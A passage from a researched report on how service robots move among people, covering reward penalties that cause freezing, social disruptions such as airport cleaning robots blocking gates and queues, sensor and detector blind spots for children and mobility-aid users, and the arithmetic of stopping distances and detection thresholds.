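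Still, the calculation shows that a child penalty twice the size of the adult one gives children only modest protection. The reward ranks children above everyone else but gives them little weight compared with a late delivery. Cross and colleagues study this kind of error in relative weights.

### Why a heavier penalty can make a robot freeze

A designer could lower the permitted risk for a child in the first choice from 29% to 1% by raising the 2024 penalty from 2 points to 98.5.

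Suppose this robot is halfway down a busy pavement and estimates a 1% chance of hitting a child on every path ahead. If it goes on and arrives at the last moment, it has a 99% chance of earning 1 point and a 1% chance of scoring −98, for an average of 0.01. The robot stands still instead, because waiting until the time limit earns 0.5. With the old penalty of 2, going on would have averaged about 0.98.

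In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Their work concerned planners that first predict where people will go and then look for a free path. If such a planner rejects any path above a fixed risk of contact, the effect is the same as putting an enormous penalty on contact.

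Chen and colleagues describe how the positions a crowd might occupy a few steps ahead can spread over the whole space, which leaves the robot nowhere to go. Trautman and Krause concluded that robots freeze because the planner treats people's paths as independent of the robot's, and that the prediction of individual people and the uncertainty in it have little to do with freezing. Pedestrians in a dense crowd make room for each other, and a robot that doesn't expect this will see no gap even if it predicts everything else perfectly. Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a feasible path typically exists when a robot freezes.

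Trautman's solution is to have the robot anticipate cooperation. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs among real people. Trautman concluded that a model of cooperation is critical for robots to move safely and efficiently in dense crowds.

This solution can endanger bystanders, because a robot that relies on people to step aside may drive at somebody who doesn't, such as a toddler or a person looking at a phone. Zhou and colleagues make their simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, which could otherwise learn to force people out of its way. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky do the same because people often overlook small robots. But a robot trained only among people who never yield is more likely to freeze, as it has no experience of people making room for it. Neither kind of training suits every crowd, since adults mostly make room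 and children may or may not.

There is some direct evidence that heavier penalties slow robots down. In *EmoBipedNav*, Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025) trained a two-legged robot to keep between 0.2 and 0.5 metres away from people, depending on their apparent emotions. The robot lost 0.1 points for each step inside that distance. When they tried a penalty of 0.6 instead, it intruded less often but moved more cautiously and took longer. They did not publish the figures for this comparison, and they chose a setting by trial and error that they call "feasible and suboptimal". The robot loses the same 0.1 points however many people it crowds at once, because they thought adding up the penalties might make it too cautious.

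A larger discomfort distance may have a similar effect. In *SocNavGym*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) trained a robot with a standard type of reward, but with a discomfort distance of 0.6 metres. It ran out of time in 10% of 100 test runs in a room with one person, and in 50% and 53% of runs in two busier rooms. In the second busy room, it stood still for an average of 81 steps out of 200. In the first, it stood still much less and travelled more than twice as far as a robot with a different reward, so its timeouts there look more like wandering than freezing.

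That other robot's reward replaced the fixed distance with a model of human discomfort learned from people's opinions. Its timeouts fell to 8% and 4% of runs in the two busier rooms. But in the first of these rooms it hit a person in 6% of runs, while the robot with the fixed distance hit nobody. It may have completed some of its runs in ways that were worse for the people in the room.

The standard reward gives a robot little reason to freeze. Standing still for ever earns nothing, so without discounting, moving towards the goal scores better unless the chance of a collision exceeds 80%. This fits the dense-crowd results of Zhou and colleagues, whose robot with the standard reward timed out in only 0.1% of runs but collided in 12.9%. Training can also fail completely, as it did in Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's 2024 experiment, where the original SARL robot, which got no credit for partial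 progress, never reached its goal. It collided in just 0.9% of runs, so anyone who checked only the collision rate would have thought it performed very well.

Freezing doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues also tested a rule-based method that treats people as repelling forces. In the dense crowd, the robot ran out of time in 69.1% of runs, which they attribute mainly to freezing, and collided in 16.5%. Their simulated pedestrians can't see the robot, so some may have walked into it. Real people would usually go around a stationary robot, but an unexplained stop can confuse them, and a heavy machine in a narrow aisle may leave them no room.

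### How commercial robots differ

These rewards come from research. Manufacturers rarely publish the scoring rules in their products, so outsiders usually can't repeat the calculation above for a particular supermarket scrubber. The scrubber may not have learned its behaviour from rewards at all. Zhu and colleagues describe the dynamic window approach, a method from the 1990s that involves no learning, as widely applied on wheeled robots. The method was also long the default short-range planner in the Robot Operating System, a popular set of free robot software.

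The dynamic window approach considers only the speeds and turns that the robot's motors can reach in the next moment. It discards any that would leave the robot unable to stop before the nearest obstacle. It then scores the remaining movements on how well they point the robot towards the goal, how much clearance they leave and how fast they are.

The planner therefore discards any movement that would cause a collision before it compares scores, so saving time cannot make up for a collision. However, the basic form of the method treats a moving person as a stationary obstacle, so the planner can accept a movement that becomes dangerous when a child runs towards the robot. The engineer also sets the weights for clearance and speed, and a low weight on clearance produces close passes, just as a short discomfort distance does. The robot can also freeze in crowds.

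Zhu and colleagues adapted this planner to their two-legged robot and compared it with their own learned system in 500 simulated runs. They switched off the emotional distances in both the training and the reward of the learned system. The older planner succeeded in 89.2% of runs and the learned system in 95.0%. The older planner was slightly faster, but it spent 415 steps too close to a person or obstacle, compared with 226 for the learned system.

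The research simulations also make navigation easier than it is in a shop. Chen and colleagues assume that the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly, so it needs no braking distance. In Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's experiments, the simulator gives the robot everyone's exact position and the correct label for each child, and they leave tests on real robots to future work. Chen and colleagues tried their software on a Segway robot, but they report only a video demonstration, without collision rates.

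In other ways the simulations are harder than real settings, because real pedestrians usually see a robot and avoid it. Commercial robots may also have a protective stop or other hard safety limits, which the simulated robots lack. The collision rates of 6.8% and 12.9%, from simulations in which pedestrians could not see the robot, are therefore not estimates of how often robots hit people in shops.

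## Social goals the robot is not given

A robot can finish a shift without touching anybody and still make a hundred people stop, step back or hurry. That shift would score close to perfect under the standard navigation reward, because the reward leaves out social goals. These are what people sharing a space want from each other's movement, such as keeping a queue in order or letting a family stay together. People mostly pursue these goals without speaking, which may be why designers rarely write them down.

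### Two cleaning robots at an airport

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) examine this problem most closely, in *Walking with Robots*. They followed two cleaning robots around a major European airport during normal working hours and recorded six hours of video. The Nilfisk Liberty SC60 is chest-high and the Ecobot 40 is hip-high. They picked 40 episodes to analyse in depth, then transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment.

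The study used clips chosen because they looked revealing, so it can't be used to estimate how often robots disrupt passengers. It was also not meant to evaluate these robots, which nobody had designed for social interaction. The robots mostly avoided collisions, so the footage is useful for showing what can go wrong even when detection and braking work.

In one episode the Ecobot was sweeping in front of a closed gate and disturbed nobody. A few moments later a plane arrived and its passengers came out. The robot drove into the gate area and got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley. According to the paper's text, the robot blocked the passengers' way, but according to a caption, they could walk around it. Eventually the cleaning supervisor had to take over and drive the robot away.

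The robot had not been given the social goal of keeping a gate clear while people are coming off a plane. The floor's purpose had changed within minutes, and a human cleaner would have seen the passengers coming and moved aside. But the objective was only part of the problem, since a manager with a flight timetable could have sent the robot elsewhere. The airport's cleaners already prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter.

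Another robot met a couple and a mother with her child, who were crossing a hall near each other but not travelling together. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived. Instead it stopped in their path, and all four people stopped too. After a few seconds, the couple went around one side of the robot and the mother and child went around the other. The robot then started moving again, into the path of the mother and child. She had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past, while the robot turned slightly towards them.

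Here the robot lacked the goals of letting people finish a manoeuvre they have begun and letting a parent and child stay together. An adult on her own could have sped up or stepped back, but the mother could go only as fast as her child.

The third episode took place at a café, where three people were queuing. The robot turned towards the counter and headed for the small gap between the first and second customers. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back, which opened a path. The robot stopped anyway and wiggled left and right while everyone stared at it. The second customer made more room. The robot's steering wheel spun all the way to the right, then all the way to the left, and it finally drove around the queue, so the third customer had to move too.

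The cleaning robot was not given the social goal of leaving the queue intact. People hold their places in a queue by standing close together, so the gap between two customers is part of the queue, even though a map of occupied squares shows it as free floor. The robot's attempt to pass through the gap made little sense even for cleaning, because only the counter and the people around it were on the other side.

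Adding a penalty for splitting queues wouldn't have helped unless the software could recognise a queue. The robot evidently detected three bodies, but nothing suggests it detected what they were doing together. The distinction between omitting a person from the objective and failing to detect them is therefore less clear for social goals than for collisions. The designer has to supply both the goal and a way to detect when it applies. This was also true outside the airport's toilets, where a robot drove between waiting travellers and their luggage and then stopped in front of the door.

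### Why people do not read a halt as yielding

Brown and colleagues call what happened to the mother and child the halting problem, a term from earlier research on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science. A vehicle stops for no visible reason, and other people can't tell whether it is letting them pass or is stuck. They wait, then start moving just as the vehicle does.

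Stopping is only a small part of how a pedestrian yields. She slows down early or changes course slightly as soon as she sees where the other person is heading, and she stays out of the way until that person has passed. The other person can read each of these movements and respond, so a sidestep is a signal as well as a way to avoid a collision. The airport robot gave no such signals before it halted, and when the pedestrians sidestepped, it did the opposite of what a person would have done.

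Brown and colleagues don't describe the robot's software, but a very simple rule would produce the same behaviour: the robot stops whenever someone is in a zone ahead of it and restarts as soon as the zone is clear. Pedestrians clear the zone by starting to walk around the robot, so it restarts just when they have committed to a new path and are right beside it. The robot follows the rule throughout, since it never moves while someone is in the zone.

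This differs from freezing, where the robot causes trouble by staying put. But a frozen robot can look the same as one that has made a protective stop or paused to let someone pass, and a pedestrian has about a second to guess which it is.

Corridor experiments suggest that some people dislike late stops even when nothing goes wrong. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026), ten young men walked towards a robot 200 times in total. Two of the four navigation methods reacted to the time left before a collision instead of the distance. These methods slowed the robot earlier and did better on physical safety, but the robot nearly stopped just before it reached the person. Some participants took this for hesitation and reported more discomfort. Still, one of these two methods had the highest median comfort rating, 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for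 the other three.

Reacting to people much earlier seems to work better. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot in a mock-up of an apartment hallway with 42 employees of the company developing it. The robot either kept a constant speed and steered around people at short range, stopped 1.2 metres away from them, slowed down at the same distance, or moved to one side of the hallway 8 metres ahead. Participants rated the early lane change as safer and smoother than the other three behaviours. One participant disliked the complete stop because "it also kind of stops me". The early lane change didn't get people to the end of the hallway any faster.

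None of the behaviours was clearly the best at a blind corner, where nobody can see 8 metres ahead. In an earlier pilot with ten people, the robot felt uncomfortably close when it moved aside at 6 metres, but when it did so at 10 metres some people found the movement confusing, presumably because they didn't connect it with themselves.

Shiba and colleagues also cite a web survey in which people watched video clips of robots passing someone. Viewers rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour. The robots and settings differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The viewers also didn't have to work out what to do next when the robot stopped, unlike someone meeting it in person.

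### Hospital wards, stations and pavements

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes how hospital staff worked with an autonomous delivery robot. Medical units resisted it, while post-partum units, which look after mothers and newborns, made it part of their work. Interruptions, corridor traffic and clutter all affected how staff responded.

Boinot's summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference to the work itself. Emergencies were rarer in the post-natal unit, and someone was always there to load linen onto the robot, so it was easy to plan around. In oncology, the robot's fixed schedule clashed with emergencies. Bakadesuyo's blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?* mentions that the robot could not tell whether it had come at a good time.

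Forlizzi gave a more psychological explanation in Scienceline's *artificial emotional intelligence* (2013). She said caregivers in a cancer ward kicked and cursed at the robot because they projected the stress of their surroundings onto it, whereas people on the maternity ward decorated it and sang to it. Both explanations may be right, but Boinot's is more useful to a designer. In oncology, the robot lacked the social goal of not interrupting someone who is busy with a very sick patient. The robot and its objective were the same on both wards, so a designer who had tested it only among new mothers would have found very little wrong. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the manufacturer, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the robot.

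Few of the people in a railway station are staff, who could get used to a robot over months. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022) studied how travellers reacted to a large commercial cleaning robot at a station. Brown and colleagues report in their summary of the study that some travellers noticed the robot and moved out of its way. They also describe a later comparison of a large sweeping robot with a smaller cleaning robot, in which the robot's size and movement affected how people walked around it. Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces* that such robots need to communicate in ways that make them easier to understand in the moment and critical situations less likely.

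Pavement delivery robots depend on the same kind of cooperation. Weinberg and colleagues watched a pilot programme in Pittsburgh and described the many brief encounters a robot has on its way through the city. Brown and colleagues group this study with other field studies of what they call accommodation work, in which bystanders clear a path, wait, or adapt their movement to the robot's. In Tallinn, passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow, although the suppliers present these robots as fully autonomous.

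Most of this work is trivial for each person who does it. Linköping University (2024) describes research in Northampton, England, on the small annoyances that robots cause in everyday life. In that article, Hannah Pelikan, one of the airport researchers, argues that designers should go and watch their products in ordinary use.

Accommodation work depends on the bystander being able to step aside. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the dropped kerb she needed to get off a busy road, leaving her in the roadway as the traffic lights changed. Someone on foot could have stepped onto the pavement beside the robot. The university suspended the trial.

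A robot's designers can build in assumptions about people's bodies without noticing. When Shiba and colleagues decided where their robot should drive in a narrow hallway, they left 0.7 metres for the other person, based on a man's width from forearm to forearm. Some wheelchairs are about that wide even without the user's hands on the wheels. The researchers do call for further studies with children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

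### Children who test the robot

Children often approach robots on purpose. Brown and colleagues cite early observations by Brščić and colleagues (2015), who found that children interfered with a robot's movement once they discovered that they could play with its sensors. Some of the children may have been malicious, as the paper's title, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, suggests, but a robot that stops when a child jumps in front of it and starts again when the child jumps away is also very fun to play with.

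The robot's software should therefore treat this play as normal behaviour. A robot trained among simulated children who ignore it, as in Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's experiments, has not been trained on a child who runs alongside it, blocks it repeatedly, or waits for it to set off so that she can jump out again. Restarting as soon as the path is clear is bad for a mother in a hurry, and worse for a child standing just outside the stopping zone to see what will happen.

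Playing with the robot may also mislead a child about how safe it is. If it stops ten times when she stands in front of it, she has good reason to believe that it always stops. But it may not stop if she approaches from behind, crouches below the scanner's beam or jumps out when it is going faster, none of which she has tested.

Brščić and colleagues had their robot escape from the children. That may protect the robot and get it back to its task, but a supermarket scrubber that drives away from one child still has to avoid everyone else in the aisle. Staff can also step in, as they did at the airport gate, but a designer who relies on this has to make sure somebody is nearby.

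### Why no single distance is right

Many designers try to capture social goals with one number, the distance a robot should keep from people. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in the 1960s described the zones of space that people keep around themselves. His intimate zone, which people reserve for those they are closest to, extends to about 0.45 metres, and his social zone runs from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. The standard reward's discomfort distance of 0.2 metres is well inside the intimate zone.

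Hall's zones come from studying people with other people. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) point out in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* that many robotics researchers still use these zones, even though people's zones around a robot differ. They had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The robot moved at either 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second, and 158 trials were usable. A hidden operator steered the robot, but the volunteers thought it was driving itself.

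Comfort rose steeply once the robot stayed more than about half a metre away, and then levelled off. The average comfort rating was 4.04 for the slower robot and 3.56 for the faster one. Comfort was most closely linked to projected time to collision, which is the distance between the robot and the person divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking.

Time to contact may matter more than distance. If someone is walking at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot 1.4 metres away, they will meet in 1 second if the robot is standing still, in 0.5 seconds if it is approaching at the same speed, and in 0.33 seconds if it is approaching at 2.8 metres per second. If it is moving away at 1.4 metres per second, they will never meet. A score based on distance alone would be the same in all four cases.

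None of these links was strong, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation with comfort was 0.27 for time to collision, 0.22 for minimum distance and 0.21 for speed. Jafari and colleagues combined six measurements to predict whether a person would be comfortable, and the predictor was right in 96 of 145 cases. Always answering "comfortable" would have been right in 95. They also tested the predictor on the same data they had used to build it. It did identify 32 of the 50 uncomfortable cases, all of which the constant answer would have missed, but it also raised 31 false alarms. A robot could use it as a rough warning, but not to tell reliably how a particular person feels.

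Researchers disagree on whether more room to the side always helps. In the hallway study, comfort seemed to peak when the robot passed 0.75 to 1 metre to the side and to fall at greater distances, although the trend was not statistically significant. Jafari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which comfort kept rising with distance. Their own volunteers were 23 to 41 years old and mostly familiar with robots, so the results don't show how a toddler or a nervous 80-year-old would react.

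The same pass can also look fine to the designer and unpleasant to the person next to the robot. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people the same robot movements in virtual reality from three positions: from above, as a developer would see them in a simulation; from the position of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres; and from that of the farthest, at 2.53 metres. Participants rated the nearest pedestrian's view significantly more disturbing than the other two. For one of the paths, the average disturbance rating was 2.5 out of 7 close up, 2.3 from above and 1.9 from far away. The differences are small and the ratings are low, but a physical robot might disturb people more than a virtual one.

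Agrawal and colleagues also had the robot slow down and nod its head at the person. At close range, this raised its sociability rating from 3.5 to 4.5, but the person did not find it any less disturbing. A supplier who asked customers only whether the robot seemed friendly would count the nod as a success and might leave the passing distance unchanged.

The distance people prefer also depends on where they are. They stand closer together in a queue than they walk in a hallway, and Brown and colleagues note that the preferred distance varies with culture, personality and situation. A robot that always kept a metre away from everyone could still cut a parent off from a child who had wandered 3 metres ahead. In a busy corridor, it might not have room to keep that distance, and would freeze. But a robot that passes at half a metre may bother nobody if it moves slowly, moves over early and is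 clearly going somewhere else.

### When a nuisance becomes a danger

In most of the airport recordings, the robot was only a nuisance. People walked around it, lost a few seconds and carried on. Brown and colleagues explain that public space is robust to disruption because people are used to obstacles and quickly restore order. This works only if bystanders have the room, time and ability to move out of the way. If they lack any of these, a robot can put someone in physical danger without touching anyone.

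*The Robot Versus the Sign* (Van den Heuvel, 2009) quotes the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who got into a hospital lift at Stanford with a robot the size of a washing machine that delivered X-ray films. As the door closed, the robot quickly turned 180 degrees to face the exit and nearly knocked him down. The same turn would have been harmless in an open lobby, but the lift had too little room for it. A person would have turned slowly or waited until the other passenger had moved.

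There was plenty of pavement around the robot, but Ackerman could not use it without the ramp. The harm also depends on where the robot forces people to go. A scrubber that makes a shopper step back into an empty aisle is only irritating, but it could kill a traveller by making her step back on a station platform. The risk to the mother and child at the airport is somewhere in between, since a small child dragged along beside a moving machine can trip.

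Brief delays can also be dangerous when someone else is waiting for help. A delivery robot that holds up a nurse in a corridor is usually a minor annoyance, but during an emergency the delay may harm her patient. Linköping University reports that emergency services in San Francisco have complained about self-driving taxis blocking the road in emergencies. The companies reply that their cars are significantly safer than human drivers. Both claims can be true, because a car that stops very readily may hit fewer people but block more ambulances.

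Better brakes would not solve these problems, except possibly the one in the lift. The robot on the dropped kerb, for example, was already stationary. Useful fixes include marking ramps and doorways on the map as places where the robot must never stop, or having it back away when someone is waiting to get past.

A nuisance can also grow if nobody deals with it. At the airport, cleaners supervised the robots, repositioned them and took over when the robots got too close to people. Brown and colleagues point out that the robots were good enough only because of this largely invisible work, and they expect the disruption to grow as robots become more common. The robot at the gate stopped being a problem when the supervisor drove it away, but a shop that buys a robot to reduce its floor staff may have nobody to do that.

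## Noticing a person and stopping in time

The airport robots got in people's way, but they mostly detected people and stopped before touching them. A robot that fails to detect someone or to stop in time can hit them even if its objective is excellent.

### What the sensors miss

Many service robots have a 2D lidar, a laser scanner with a flat beam that can't detect anything entirely above or below it. In simulations for *Parse Geometry from a Line* (2016), a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor missed the seats of chairs, and one at 80 centimetres missed low rubbish bins. The higher scanner would also miss a crawling baby.

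A low scanner can miss the base of an object that is wider at the bottom. *Omobot* (2024) describes a home robot that searches for people who have fallen. The robot had one collision in 30 minutes, and the paper suggests that such collisions happen because lidar can detect the stem of an office chair but not its wider feet. People are also wider at the bottom, since their toes stick out well in front of their shins.

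Adding sensors helps, but each has its own blind spots. In *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber*, Yan, Schreiberhuber and colleagues (2020) put a 2D lidar 15 centimetres above the floor and a 3D lidar, which scans many planes at once, at 80 centimetres. They note that a 3D lidar on top of a robot often leaves blind spots in the driving direction. If half of their 3D lidar's 30-degree vertical range lies below the horizontal, its lowest beam reaches the floor 3 metres away. That beam would pass over a crawling baby, whose back is perhaps 40 centimetres high, once she is within 1.5 metres. To cover such blind spots, they also pointed a depth camera at the floor.

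Robots can also fail to detect people who are lying down. *PERAL* (2025), which presents a ball-shaped robot whose lidar tilts as it rolls, reports that ordinary horizontal lidar often misses targets on the floor. The tilting lidar detected a human-sized dummy. A fixed scanner 15 centimetres above the floor would probably detect the chest of an adult lying down but miss an outstretched arm, or the hair of someone sleeping on the floor.

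Some scanners also can't measure anything very close. The lidar in *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) had a minimum range of about 50 centimetres, and when an obstacle was closer than that, the software reported the path as clear. That vehicle could fly and drive, but the same fault in a floor scrubber would endanger a child leaning against it when it sets off. Glass causes a similar error at longer range. Laser light mostly passes through it, so the scanner measures the wall behind a glass door, and the robot may drive into the door while someone is standing behind it.

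Detecting an obstacle is easier than recognising a person. Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics*, compared person-recognition software for several sensors in a food warehouse. The 2D lidar software was the weakest overall. Carts and brooms often blocked the low beam, and one of the two scenes included people sitting and kneeling. In the other scene, with one or two people standing upright in a storeroom, the best 2D methods beat all but the newest software for 3D lidar and depth cameras. A planner that leaves extra room for people has to recognise them, but a protective stop doesn't, because it can brake for a person or a crate without telling them apart.

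### Children, canes and wheelchairs

Robots with cameras usually recognise people with a detector, software that has learned from labelled images to draw a box around each person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images containing 19,524 adults and 591 children. This is how often the detectors missed them:

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
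|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| By day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| By night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, the best with children | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| PRNet, the worst with children | 44.7% | 61.3% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. A detector that misses fewer people overall doesn't necessarily have a smaller disparity between children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed fewer children and fewer adults than PRNet did, but it missed children five times as often as adults.

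These figures don't transfer directly to a shop. The images came from cameras on cars, the night figures rest on only about 70 children, and two annotators judged age by eye. Li and colleagues left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, which probably makes the results too favourable. But they also counted a person as missed if the detector's box covered her badly, and a robot might well brake for such a box. They suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. A child 2 metres away in a supermarket aisle fills much of the picture, so the gap between children and adults may be smaller there.

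Children's smaller size may not be the only reason detectors miss them. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao (2019) found that all 24 of the best methods at the time missed children more often than adults. He suggests that the training images contain few children, partly because children are at school when researchers take street pictures, and that children run, play and bend down more than adults. Both explanations also apply when a child is only 2 metres away.

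Newer work has not settled the question. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested older and newer detectors for bias by posture rather than age. They found biases against people with parallel legs and straight elbows and against people in side view, which is roughly how a shopper looks while reading a shelf. According to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), standard datasets still lack age labels and often fail to represent young pedestrians. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites two recent studies as confirming that children are harder to detect. It also reports that the latest detectors have improved most on small objects and dense scenes, which should help them detect children in particular, but it gives no separate miss rates for children and adults.

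Detectors seem to fail people with mobility aids mainly by putting them in the wrong category. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) tested seven detectors on footage of student volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, filmed from a pole 4 metres high. It scored them on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector finds the members of a category without false alarms. The best score was 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 14.0 for cane users. The detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, so the low score doesn't mean they overlooked the person. But a robot programmed to assume that ordinary pedestrians will step aside would then assume the same of someone who may be unable to.

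Lidar has a more basic problem with white canes, which can fit between its beams. If a scanner takes one reading per degree, the beams are 3.5 centimetres apart at a distance of 2 metres. Wheelchairs are easier to detect, and *DROW* (2016) detected them well from 2D lidar alone, though it often confused them with walking frames. But in interviews for *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), nine people with mobility disabilities doubted that pavement robots could get around them properly, because their own movements differ from those of people on foot.

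### How far ahead the robot must react

Once a robot has registered someone, it still has to stop. During its reaction time *t*, it keeps moving at its full speed *v* and covers *vt*. If it then brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, it needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its original speed. The stopping distance is therefore

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The reaction time includes waiting for the next measurement, processing it and applying the brakes. In the corridor trials by Jafari and colleagues, the robot's cameras delivered people's positions ten times a second, so waiting alone could take up to 0.1 seconds.

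Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.56 metres while braking, about 1.0 metre in all, and stops after 1.05 seconds. A child running towards it at 2 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. To stop before they meet, the robot has to start reacting when she is about 3.1 metres away. She may still run into it after it has stopped.

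| Robot's speed | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Child's distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.55 s | 1.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.8 s | 1.6 m | 2.15 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.05 s | 2.1 m | 3.1 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.6 m | 1.3 s | 2.6 m | 4.2 m |

Most of the gap is needed because the child is moving, so a designer who tests the brakes against a stationary cardboard box will badly underestimate it. Robots can't always brake harder, since a tall robot can tip over and a floor scrubber drives on a floor it has just made wet. If the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the gap needed at 1.5 metres per second grows to 5.2 metres.

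Speed and separation monitoring uses this calculation in reverse. The robot keeps measuring the distance to the nearest person and limits its speed so that it can always stop in time. With the numbers in the table, it may drive at 1.5 metres per second while everyone is at least 3.1 metres away, but must slow to 1 metre per second when someone is 2.15 metres away and to 0.5 at 1.3 metres. It must have stopped by 0.6 metres, because the child would cover that distance before the brakes came on. Engineers also add a margin for measurement errors. Standards for industrial robots define versions of this method, though they don't necessarily bind the supplier of a supermarket robot.

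A protective stop with a fixed zone is a simpler safeguard. Yan and colleagues built a scrubber whose 2D lidar, bumpers and other simple sensors can trigger the emergency brake independently of the software that recognises people.

Neither version works beyond the sensors' range. If a child could run out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, the robot in the example must already be moving at 0.3 metres per second or less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation* (Anas, Ong and Malik, 2023) tested a robot with its scanner limited to a range of 0.6 metres, and the robot reached its goal in every simulated test. But the robot was small, with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second, and the obstacles were slow too. If a child were running at a robot with the same range and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, no speed above zero would be safe.

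### False stops and missed people

Speed and separation monitoring is safest if the robot assumes that anyone might suddenly run at it, but in a busy aisle such a robot would hardly move. If it assumes instead that people stand still, it can travel at 1.5 metres per second with a gap of 1 metre and do its work. How cautious it is around children therefore depends largely on how fast it assumes people move, which isn't part of its objective.

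Detectors involve a similar choice. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the robot reacts only if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the robot miss fewer people but stop more often for posters and coat stands. Linder and colleagues compared detectors partly at the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that gives equal weight to avoiding false alarms and to finding everyone. That weighting is reasonable for ranking software but hard to defend for deciding when a heavy robot should brake.

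If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, any threshold for stopping implies how many needless stops are as bad as one missed person. A designer who considers one missed person as bad as 99 needless stops should make the robot stop whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1%. A threshold of 10% implies that a missed person is only as bad as nine needless stops. This ratio is the same kind of weight as a collision penalty in a reward function, though a supplier may never have discussed it.

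Pressure to finish the task tends to raise the threshold. A robot that checks ten images a second checks 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If one image in 10,000 causes a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about 29 times per shift. Staff will complain about these stops by the end of the first day, but a year may pass before the robot misses a child.

Engineers can prevent many false stops by making the robot wait for three detections in a row, but at ten images a second this adds 0.2 seconds to its reaction time. In the 1.5-metre example, the robot and the child get another 0.7 metres closer in that time, so the gap needed grows from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. Missed detections also delay the robot's reaction. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images and each miss were independent, it would miss her three times in a row only 9% of the time. But a crouching or half-hidden child usually stays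 hard to detect from one image to the next, so the real figure is probably higher.

The same pressure can affect speed limits. Suppose a manager raises the top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second to finish the floor before opening time, and nobody enlarges the 3.1-metre braking zone. The robot brakes as designed but is still moving at 0.9 metres per second when it hits the running child. How badly she is hurt depends largely on the robot's weight and shape. An investigator might record this as a braking failure, although the cause was a decision about how much finishing on time mattered.

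### Caution around unpredictable people

A robot could be most cautious around the people who need it. In *Stranger Danger!* (2024), Pohland, Tan and colleagues trained a robot to estimate how far each pedestrian departs from expected behaviour. The robot's reward falls if it comes closer to a pedestrian than a "discomfort distance", which starts at 0.2 metres and grows with that estimate. In 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed a mixture of movement rules, total collisions fell from 153 with Chen and colleagues' original software to 28. The robot took about as long to reach its goal as before.

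The changed reward was an important part of this. Without the changed reward, training among erratic pedestrians reduced collisions to 39, but collisions rose again to 84 when Pohland and colleagues added the estimate of unpredictability. Training robots to keep a larger fixed distance from everyone was no substitute, because they often ran out of time.

This robot learned to keep its distance but not to slow down. Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that distance is less useful in tight spaces and leave changes of speed to future work. They describe an earlier method that drives more slowly whenever anyone nearby is unpredictable, which also slows the robot for everyone else. That drawback seems acceptable in a shop aisle, where there is often no room to move aside. In the table above, slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts the gap needed from 3.1 to 1.3 metres.

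Predicting where people will go may help less than slowing down. In the corridor trials by Jafari and colleagues, methods that slowed the robot early were safer, and adding a two-second forecast of the person's path made little difference. The forecast assumed that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, which is a poor assumption for young children.

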